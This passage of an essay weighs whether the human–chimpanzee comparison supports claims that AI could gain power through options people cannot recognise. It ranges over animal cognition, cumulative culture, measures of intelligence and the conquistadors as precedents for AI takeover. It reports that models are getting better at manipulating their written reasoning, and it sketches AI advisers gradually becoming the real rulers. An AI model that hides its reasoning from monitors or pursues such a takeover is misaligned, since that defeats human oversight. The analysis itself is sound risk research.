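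But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students had no practice. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) recounts how Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students until they surpassed him. Collins had spread the original claim in a blog post twelve years earlier and wrote the 2024 post to correct it.

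Humans probably have a clear lead in working memory more generally, meaning the ability to hold several things in mind and do something with them. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, against about seven for adult humans. That would put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. Both figures are uncertain. Read first inferred the chimpanzee number from how wild chimpanzees crack nuts, and some psychologists put the human number at four. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four, and one young animal remembered more than seven.

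If Read and colleagues are right about the gap, a fairly modest difference in brains could have large consequences. They argue that some kinds of reasoning require holding several items in mind at once. A loan, for example, involves a lender, a borrower, a sum and a date, and a mind that can hold only two of these at a time may never form the idea. This supports the brain explanation. It also supports premise 1, because it gives a reason why chimpanzees might never manage some human activities, however much help they had.

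### A box with three stages

*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on whether groups build on what their members discover. The researchers gave a puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and stickers of increasing size for the children.

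After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. Animals trained to demonstrate the solution did not help their groups much. None of the capuchins reached the third stage in 53 hours. Among the children, 15 of 35 reached it in two and a half hours.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues recorded 23 occasions on which one child told another what to do ("push that button there") and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily give food to another. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had copied others or had received gifts. The team also tested other explanations, such as animals giving up because others stole their food or because dominant animals monopolized the box, and found no support for them. The primatologist Victoria Horner was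 not fully persuaded. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she wondered whether children would have been as generous with sweets, and said that chimpanzees might need more time.

A more serious difficulty came from an experiment that Dean and Kendal later helped to publish. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each, with nobody to copy. Nine of them reached the third stage, compared with 15 in groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Being in a group mattered more at the start, since 19 of the children working alone never solved even the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups. Perhaps other children mainly made the box seem worth trying.

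So the box does not measure what a group can do that an individual cannot. The new figures even help the brain explanation when compared with the results for chimpanzees. About a quarter of the children, working alone, solved in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved in 30 hours with other chimpanzees. But these children had already absorbed three or four years of culture. They had grown up among doors, buttons and dials, and they understood an adult who explained in English that the stickers got better and better.

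### What bees and chimpanzees can copy

Many researchers used to think that only humans could learn skills from others that they couldn't invent themselves. In March 2024, two teams published evidence against this.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the box for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened it. Even the bees that the team trained as demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the team hid a temporary reward under it. Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the blue tab.

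How they learned it is less clear. All five had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement, and none of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned it. A bee that follows close behind a squeezing demonstrator makes much the same movement, so it may pick up the skill without the more demanding kinds of imitation.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees living in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. Their apparatus worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer go back, and then peanuts came out. For three months the machines stood in the enclosures with about 75 balls lying around each one. The chimpanzees wanted the peanuts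 badly enough to break the lid off, but none worked the drawer. The team then taught one female in each group, which took eight short sessions, and over the next two months 14 others learned.

Each of the 14 had watched at least nine successes from close by, but a chimpanzee called Maggie saw 289 and never got a peanut out of the machine. The estimated share of learning that came from watching others ranges from 18.5 to 100 percent. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cannot say whether the animals copied the technique or only noticed which parts of the machine mattered. In a 2023 experiment described in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary did not learn to make and use sharp stone flakes under any of six kinds of demonstration.

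Even on a cautious reading, some animals can learn from others what they failed to work out for themselves. But species other than ours rarely seem to do this again and again, with improvements. A bumblebee colony in a temperate climate usually dies out within the year, and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced foragers, so colonies generally have to start again each year. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that chimpanzees did develop nut-cracking, honey extraction and termite fishing in steps. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes his argument seriously but calls the results minimal compared with what humans have done, and adds that observers have had to infer the steps without seeing them happen.

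A small difference in how well a group keeps its knowledge could make a very large difference to how much it eventually knows. Suppose a group invents ten useful techniques every generation and forgets a fixed share of those it knows. If it forgets half, the number it knows levels off at 20. If it forgets a twentieth, the number levels off at 200, although the members are no more inventive. If old techniques make new ones easier to invent, as metal tools did, the number may not level off at all.

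The vending machine is also relevant to premise 1. The chimpanzees that mastered it were taught that a ball produces peanuts, but they had no idea of the electric dispenser inside, let alone the experimenters' reasons for putting it there. Nothing in these experiments suggests that more teaching would have led them to the idea of a price or a court ruling, so the premise seems to hold, at least for chimpanzees taught by the methods tried so far.

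### When people lose what they knew

If human power comes mostly from culture, people with modern brains should do badly without the right cultural knowledge. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich, gives evidence from Arctic exploration. European expeditions starved in places where Inuit families lived, because the explorers did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes. The explorers were intelligent, well equipped and highly motivated, but they could not work out how to do these things in time.

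The most debated case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They made no bone tools and did not eat fish with scales, although older sites on the island contain both bone points and fish bones. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that isolation had caused these losses and gave a mathematical model of how.

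In the model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Results vary, with a spread of β, so a few people do better than the person they copied, by luck or experiment. Henrich derived the average change in skill per generation as

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where 0.577 is a mathematical constant (Euler's) and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is what copying loses. The second is what lucky copiers add, and it grows with N because a larger group has more of them. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens when N equals e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, a group needs about 620 learners to maintain the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550. On those made-up numbers, an island of 4,000 people would keep the easier craft and slowly lose the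 harder one, with no change in anyone's brain.

Critics have attacked both the model and the history. Dwight Read, who later wrote the review of working memory, objected that the result depends on everyone being able to find and copy the best practitioner. Where children mostly learn from their parents, a larger population helps much less. Read also argued that climate and the way people get their food predict how elaborate hunter-gatherers' tools are, and that the Tasmanian toolkit suited Tasmania. The dates also fit Henrich's account poorly. Fish bones disappear from the sites only about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after the island was cut off, and people may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish were more worth the effort.

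The critics may well be right about Tasmania, but their account doesn't support the idea that brains alone explain human power. In both accounts, people with fully modern brains lived for thousands of years with a small set of tools, and what they made depended on their neighbours, their numbers or their surroundings.

### The long delay

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. Farming is roughly 12,000 years old, the first towns perhaps 9,000 and writing about 5,000, so humans spent about 96 percent of their history without any of them. Most of the shift in mammal biomass towards humans and their livestock has happened since 1850.

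In *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the later growth came from culture. The first claim is too strong. Long before farming, humans had fire and spears and had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Another commenter notes that early modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from one another. But Chapman's main point holds. Human power grew by orders of magnitude in a period when brains can have changed only slightly, so better brains cannot be the direct cause of that growth.

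The human brain may still have given humans their power indirectly, by starting a process that took a long time to become noticeable. Anything that grows by compounding looks late and sudden in hindsight. If the stock of human technique had doubled every 10,000 years from the beginning, half of it would have appeared in the last 10,000 years without any new cause. Climate may also have held the process back. People in several unconnected parts of the world took up farming within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which would be a strange coincidence if only the state of their knowledge had mattered.

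### Culture needs a brain that can absorb it

*Limits to Learning* gives an extreme version of the culture explanation. It claims that the difference in intelligence between an individual human and a chimpanzee is "small to none", that even a cat's brain could match a language model if someone could set its connections directly, and that humans dominate because they were "simply first" to start imitating one another in earnest.

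This is hard to reconcile with the results of raising chimpanzees in human homes, which psychologists have done since the 1930s. Some of the animals learned to use dozens of signs or symbols, but none came to talk, read or argue as the children of those households did. The chimpanzees had different brains from the children despite being offered much the same culture, while the Arctic explorers' case involved a difference in culture between people with the same brains. Both differences had large effects, as one would expect if human power depends on both a particular sort of brain and a large body of inherited culture.

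The essay grants that evolution has prepared human brains to absorb culture quickly. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "intelligent". Someone who learns other people's solutions faster will soon be able to achieve more goals in more situations, and in that sense is more intelligent, wherever the solutions came from. Premise 2 is then true of educated adults, who draw on what thousands of generations found out. It is much less clearly true of what they could have worked out by themselves.

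Culture may also have shaped the brain in return. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested this idea on orangutans in zoos. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones and so have more chances to learn from each other. If social learning favours better brains over many generations, Sumatrans should also be better at solving problems alone, and Forss and colleagues found that they were. The study compared only two species, though, and the Sumatrans also handled the tasks more cautiously and gently, which may have helped them. But the result fits the view that among human ancestors, better learners built up more culture and more culture rewarded better learners. If so, it would be hard to separate the contributions of brains and culture to human power.

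Premise 2 should therefore become the claim that humans gained their power because they had minds good at learning from each other, and did so in large numbers over a very long time.

### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* mainly argues that people who infer from humans and chimpanzees that the smarter species wins are relying on one case, and that other cases are easy to find. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards and lions they share parts of Africa with, yet these big cats quite often kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the landscape to make themselves safe. The author, a self-described amateur, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls it. Some qualitative divide may therefore separate humans from other animals, and nobody knows whether there is another one above us.

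Readers of the essay replied that the differences in intelligence between other animals are small and all lie at a low level, where teeth and muscle still decide most encounters. Intelligence might start to give an advantage only past some threshold. One reader suggested that the threshold is the ability to make weapons better than any animal's natural ones, and another suggested shelter and stored food. The essay's author favours accumulated knowledge. If any of these is right, leopards are not evidence against the power of intelligence. But a threshold that humans have already crossed is not evidence that more intelligence would bring a second change as large as the first.

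Another reader objected to the idea that the cleverer side wins. The cleverer side does win at chess, but many real conflicts are more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats a cleverer one who can still steer, because the clever driver's best reply is to swerve. Biologists use the same game to explain why animals often settle for a display and seldom fight to the death. Greater intelligence therefore does not guarantee victory in every contest, though humans have rarely faced other animals in contests of this kind.

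We may also have only one case to study because the first species to accumulate culture prevents a second. If *Limits to Learning* is right that the first such species spreads too fast for any other to catch up, no observer would ever find two side by side. The closest to a second case are the Neanderthals, who had brains about as large as ours, made complex tools and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans moved into their territory. Nobody has established why they disappeared, so it would be rash to attribute their disappearance to a difference in intelligence.

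A 2026 review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, argues that it is not meaningful to describe large-brained primates as uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. If so, this would undercut both the claim that humans gained power over other animals because they were higher on a scale of intelligence and the reply about leopards, which depends on chimpanzees being higher on that scale than cats.

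A single species, humans, came to produce effects that its nearest relatives cannot conceive, and one case is enough to show that this can happen. The conclusion about AI is likewise only that a system *could* do this. One case doesn't show how often a large advantage in intelligence leads to such effects, so anyone who thinks it probably would needs reasons from outside the animal kingdom.

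## How far the comparison carries over to AI

Premise 3 is that an AI could exceed humans in intelligence by about as much as humans exceed other animals. The animal evidence makes such a gap easier to imagine, but the gap between AI and humans might be smaller or of a different kind. Critics have pointed out several ways in which the relationship between AI and humans differs from the one between humans and chimpanzees, some of which make a large gap less likely and others more likely.

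### Whether the leap can happen twice

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the leap from chimpanzees to modern humans cannot happen again. He calls it a zero-to-one difference, a step from nothing to something. Humans have symbolic language, which chimpanzees lack, and any educated human can learn about the history of life or the limits on space travel. Humans also build on their ancestors' inventions, which chimpanzees do not do, and have gone from harvesting no energy beyond their food to harvesting hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine could extend both achievements but could not repeat the first step. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. It also could not be the first to discover evolution by natural selection, because humans have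 already done so.

Vinding draws on two earlier writers who make a similar point about comprehension. One is the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to the claim that future machines would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". He replied that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Because people can think abstractly and have whole sciences of mind, he argued, they can understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own.

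The writer Ramez Naam considered an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star and powered by it. He can calculate how much computing it could do before the star died, and he knows that the speed of light would delay messages between two such computers. He also expects from evolutionary theory that programs inside one would compete for its finite resources and that some would be parasites. Chimpanzees cannot describe human politics even this roughly. Naam thinks people today could understand more about the world ten million years from now than humans before symbolic thought could have understood about ours.

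Hanson and Naam, however, describe limits and general tendencies. Knowing a laboratory's floor area and electricity bill can rule out some kinds of work, but it doesn't reveal what the staff are working on. Their arguments give good reason to doubt that an AI would have many ungraspable options, but much weaker reason to doubt that it would have many unrecognisable ones. The tenth-century householder had symbolic language and cumulative technology, and still could not have told from the blueprint that an air conditioner would work.

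That case also gives a reason to doubt that the leap was a single step. Vinding himself says it unfolded gradually, through culture, and sped up in recent centuries. People spoke for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote, and wrote for thousands of years before anyone did systematic experiments. Writing and experiment each gave people abilities that their ancestors, with the same brains, had entirely lacked. If all of this counts as one step from zero to one, another such step is impossible by definition. If it was a series of steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the series to have ended just before the present.

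Vinding would presumably reply that later steps add less, because humans now have theories that explain most of what goes on around them decently well. This is convincing for planetary motion but less so for ageing or mental illness, where researchers still can't reliably predict whether a new treatment will work before they try it on patients.

Another threshold would presumably be an ability that humans lack altogether and that makes further abilities easier to gain, as language did. One candidate is passing a skill directly from one mind to another. A surgeon can pass on thirty years of practice only through years of training, but a company can copy a trained AI system in full. A second candidate is the ability to inspect and rewrite one's own mental workings.

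A third candidate is a much larger working memory. Dwight Read and colleagues argued that a mind able to hold only two items at once may never form the idea of a loan, and there may be ideas that need seventy items at once. But people can use pencil and paper to break a large problem into parts and work through them one at a time. That may be enough if universality is true, meaning that any mind that can form explanations can understand anything understandable, given enough time and memory.

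The shortness of this list is only weak evidence that there are no further thresholds, since a chimpanzee making such a list could not have included language. It is also not evidence that further thresholds exist.

It matters whether there are more thresholds, because greater intelligence may bring little extra power unless it crosses one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. An AI that was much more intelligent than people but had crossed no new threshold might likewise not be especially powerful.

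### One scale or many

Comparing two gaps requires a way to measure both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from mice through chimpanzees to the village idiot and Einstein, seems to provide one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates what this scale would imply. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Vinding objects that the range of human ability is wider than the scale suggests, at least in chess.

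Other critics reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, says that no scientific evidence supports ranking animals such as the parrot, the octopus and the blue whale by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but much of its other thinking is dim by human standards. Kelly concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects artificial minds to be outside human experience but not above it, and compares AI to the aeroplane, which flies with propellers and fixed wings, unlike any bird.

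Kelly also appeals to the engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a mind that does many things should do none of them as well as a specialist. This argument is weaker now than when he made it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that reasoning models operate computers, carry out research projects and are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. A dedicated program may still outperform them at a particular task, but the trade-off has not kept them from surpassing people in several fields.

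Pachocki agrees with Kelly that this kind of intelligence is "not directly comparable" to the human kind, but he doesn't find that reassuring. To be very useful or very dangerous, he writes, an AI needs to surpass people in enough abilities, not necessarily all. As it overtakes people in more respects, they also find it harder to tell how capable it is.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most careful case against measuring intelligence on a single scale. Like Russell, they define intelligence by success in achieving goals. Since there are countless possible goals and environments, anyone who wants a single score must decide how much each one counts, and equally reasonable weights might give the same system very different scores. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities,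 sometimes within a single field.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss an example that bears directly on inconceivable effects. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition program will put it in the wrong category. In a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people could not see, though many had taken the errors to show that such programs understand nothing. The programs were using this information even though nobody would call them more intelligent than humans overall.

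To have an option that its observers cannot recognise, a system only needs to know or notice something they do not. A mind very unlike a human one might have many such options without being far more intelligent than humans on any scale. Critics of a single scale of intelligence therefore make it harder to say what premise 3 means, but they also suggest a way to reach the conclusion without it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of the criticism. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website, they answer "No" and agree that gains in intelligence may run into bottlenecks and may not always bring power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a clear qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. Carlsmith makes the same point with an analogy to houses, saying that many things make a house good to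 live in, but a mansion can still be better than a shack.

This reply works when one side is ahead in nearly everything that matters, because the choice of weights then makes little difference. Humans and chimpanzees seem to be such a case. Later experiments with practised students and the review by Read and colleagues make it unlikely that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, a claim Vinding repeats. AI systems and humans are not yet such a case, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. If they are right, a superintelligence in the strict sense, better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, may never exist.

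Premise 3 can still hold in a narrower form. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. A system that was far better than people at research but very bad at folding laundry might still discover things nobody could have anticipated.

### Minds that learn from human culture

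Humans inherited genes from their ape ancestors, but no written knowledge. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and humans choose how to train them. This affects the comparison in more than one way.

AI gets a much faster start than humans did. Humans took some 300,000 years to build up their knowledge and techniques, while an AI system can absorb a large part of what has been written down during its training. If culture explains much of human power, AI starts with what took humans longest to acquire.

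Vinding argues that human power grew through culture, in networks of people and in what they built, so anyone who credits it to individual brains will expect too much from improving one machine. But Carlsmith notes that AI systems could also work in groups and invent technology. He adds that a corporation is more capable than one person but still depends on the abilities of its human members. A corporation made up entirely of AI systems would not have that limit.

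Inherited culture cannot by itself put AI ahead of humanity, because humanity already has it. It can put one system ahead of any one person, since nobody can read everything. A lead over everyone together would have to come from what AI systems add to that culture. People can learn from those additions and use AI themselves, whereas chimpanzees could not learn from human discoveries or use them.

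A shared culture should also make AI easier to understand. A system that has learned from human writing uses human words and concepts, so people can ask it what it is doing, whereas the gorillas at Kahuzi-Biéga cannot ask the miners. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. But Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable, because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

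People also steer the development of AI, which is Carlsmith's main reason for thinking the comparison is imperfect. It is less clear how well they can steer it. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times and are sometimes surprised by the result. Developing AI is perhaps more like breeding dogs than designing a bridge, but a breeder can still stop the process, whereas chimpanzees could not stop human evolution.

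On balance, AI's human origin makes it more plausible that AI will surpass people in many fields. It also gives reason to doubt that people will understand AI as little as gorillas understand the tantalum trade.

### What machines have that brains lack

Kelly suggests that humans may already be at the limit of intelligence. He argues that intelligence presumably has a limit, as temperature and speed do, and that there is no evidence that this limit is far above human level. But many of the limits that neuroscientists have found apply only to biological brains.

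Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains why evolution could not easily make the human brain much better. The brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight and already uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. A larger brain needs longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, so signals take longer to travel. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent.

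Making neurons smaller and packing them closer together would shorten the distances between them, but it would also make them misfire more. A neuron fires by opening protein valves, and heat alone can open them. A large axon has so many valves that one opening by accident makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than a hundred times a second. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge who helped to calculate this, concluded that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit on thinness. He thinks brains are more likely to face diminishing returns than a hard limit on what they can do.

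Computer chips face a similar trade-off between noise, energy and size, but engineers can start again with a new design, while evolution has to modify existing parts. Carlsmith gives figures for the difference between brains and computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, and optical signals between computers are about a million times faster. Computers also don't have to fit inside a skull, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse.

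One tick of a processor does much less than one neuron, so these ratios do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a deliberately generous allowance of a thousand transistor switches in a row for each neural signal. Even then, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human and get through a year of human thought in about 53 minutes. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and it assumes enough hardware to imitate some hundred billion neurons at once.

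This kind of lead is in speed, and Vernor Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog suggests that speed may not be enough. *Are Human Brains Universal?* distinguishes quantitative advantages that a superintelligence might have, such as a larger working memory and better recall, from qualitative ones, such as following many trains of thought simultaneously. It predicts that even with both, a superintelligence would do only what humans could do in principle, but more efficiently. A team of people can already follow many trains of thought at once, although its members have to spend much of their time explaining things to one another.

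Copying may matter more than speed. In Joseph Henrich's model of how groups keep their skills, people typically lose some skill when they copy others. Software can be copied exactly, so this loss would be zero, and under the model, skill would then rise in a group of any size, provided its members try different things. Read objected that in real societies people often cannot find or copy the best practitioner, but a company can replace every copy of an AI system with the best one overnight.

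The proviso matters because identical copies may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A million copies of one system could try far fewer different things than a million people would.

Speed and copying are therefore good reasons to expect that machines could build up knowledge much faster than people do. They give little reason to expect a difference in kind, unless exact copying turns out to be a new threshold. A gap in knowledge is enough to produce unrecognisable options, but ungraspable options would require something more.

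### The twentieth century beside the tenth

In an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity fighting a hostile superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century" and to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*. The fight between centuries might be nearly as one-sided as the other, even though both sides would have the same kind of brain.

The inference from past centuries starts with people in the tenth century, who could not have recognised many of the methods of the twentieth. People today probably could not recognise many of the thirtieth century's methods either. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a human would do a thousand years of human thinking in about five weeks, so it might have some of those methods fairly soon.

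The historical record is less regular than this suggests. A European soldier from the year 900 would have recognised nearly every weapon in use in 1200. Most of what would have baffled him appeared after about 1600, when people began to experiment systematically, and much of it after 1850. The evidence therefore fits a single burst of discovery better than a rule that people in every millennium would be baffled by the technology of the next. Another burst may come, but it could be smaller if Vinding is right that some fundamental discoveries can be made only once.

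The last step also treats a thousand years of thinking as a thousand years of progress. Kelly calls this mistake "thinkism". He observes that living cells grow at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The twentieth century also had many more people than the tenth, and more laboratories and factories.

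The comparison still supports part of the case for AI because, as with the air conditioner, a large lead in knowledge can give one side options that the other would not recognise. An AI would also need enough equipment to use that knowledge.

### The Spanish conquests

An even smaller gap can let one group defeat another. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the conquistadors, the Spanish soldiers who conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, as people who became dominant through relatively small advantages and no difference in brains. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives the fullest version of this argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which adds a Portuguese commander, Afonso de Albuquerque. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his figures differ a little from those in textbooks. For example, he gives Hernán Cortés about 500 men and 13 horses, while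 Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* lists 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon.

| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | 500 to 600 on landing, about 1,000 in the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | An empire of several million, with 80,000 to 300,000 warriors in the final battle | A larger empire, with about 40,000 men near the emperor when he was captured | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannon |
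| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and local peoples | Crucial to his success |
| Disease | Smallpox broke out during the campaign | An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire | Played no part |
| Result | The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, fell | The Inca capital, Cuzco, fell in 1533, though fighting went on until 1572 | Portugal held key ports |

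Kokotajlo thinks European technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he points out that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that they fought mostly with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He suspects the Spaniards' other advantage was experience, since they had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

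Critics reply that Kokotajlo underrates the conquistadors' technology. The Aztecs had no steel and no horses, and their obsidian blades shattered against Spanish metal. The dispute is partly about what counts as a "small" advantage. Kokotajlo agrees that the armour mattered a great deal in battle, but says the advantage looked modest beforehand. He would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size, and they brought down empires about ten thousand times larger.

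That last comparison is misleading, though, because Europeans made up only about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. The rest were local warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a city whose people resented Aztec power. The battle was largely between two Mesoamerican coalitions, but that doesn't explain how a few hundred foreigners came to lead the winning side and later rule their own allies. Kokotajlo argues that conquest depends mostly on persuading people to obey. Each victory brought the Spaniards new allies, so they never had to be stronger than the whole empire at once.

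Historians disagree with him most over disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as military resources and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlán. In Peru, the epidemic arrived before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. Critics add that people in Africa already had some immunity to the diseases that had devastated the Americas, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century.

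Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after Cortés had held the emperor captive for months, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that Albuquerque won without any epidemic. The critics answer that Albuquerque took ports and never tried to take an empire. They seem to have the stronger argument about Mexico and Peru, since nobody can say how far the Spaniards would have got against healthy and united opponents. But Kokotajlo can still make the weaker, well-supported claim that a small force with moderate advantages can sometimes take over a society already in crisis.

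None of these victories depended on means that the losing side could not conceive. In 1532 the Inca emperor Atahualpa knew where Pizarro's men were and, according to Macmillan, invited them to meet him in Cajamarca because he was curious about them. They ambushed him there and took him prisoner. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant described the kidnapping as a weak form of uncontainability, because it was so far outside what the Inca expected. Another objected that the Inca understood deception well. Atahualpa had just fought a war against his own brother. The Spaniards were also able to extort an enormous ransom in gold for him, which makes sense only if both sides knew what a hostage was, so the ambush was at most an option the Inca had not foreseen.

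Smallpox came closest to being inconceivable, but the Spaniards did not understand it either, because nobody in the sixteenth century knew what a virus was. Their immunity gave them an advantage that did not come from intelligence.

The conquests are therefore a better precedent for the gorilla problem than for inconceivable effects. They suggest that an AI with a fairly modest lead might gain power over people through alliances and good timing. Everyone involved could understand each step of the scenario Kokotajlo imagines, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

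The people the Spaniards defeated could also learn from what had happened to them. Pizarro's men installed Manco Inca as a puppet emperor, but he escaped and raised a rebellion. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although they failed to retake Cuzco.

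## Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

A side that knows less may be unable to recognise the other side's options, but it can often catch up by learning. If an option is ungraspable, no amount of explanation would help. Such options exist only if there are ideas that human minds can never grasp, and most of the philosophers and scientists who have debated whether such ideas exist were not thinking about AI.

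### Closed to the monkey, open to humans

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans can grasp things that a monkey cannot, such as what an electron is. Electrons exist even though monkeys cannot think about them.

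McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only of things it has perceived. It could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not form the idea of a molecule. He thinks people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people cannot discover that property by looking inward or by studying the brain. For example, it seems that anyone who understood a full theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would know what that experience is like. McGinn thinks humans cannot know this, so they could not fully understand the theory.

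McGinn also mentions a precedent that should make people cautious. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke concluded that the true science of matter would always be beyond human minds, and McGinn concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

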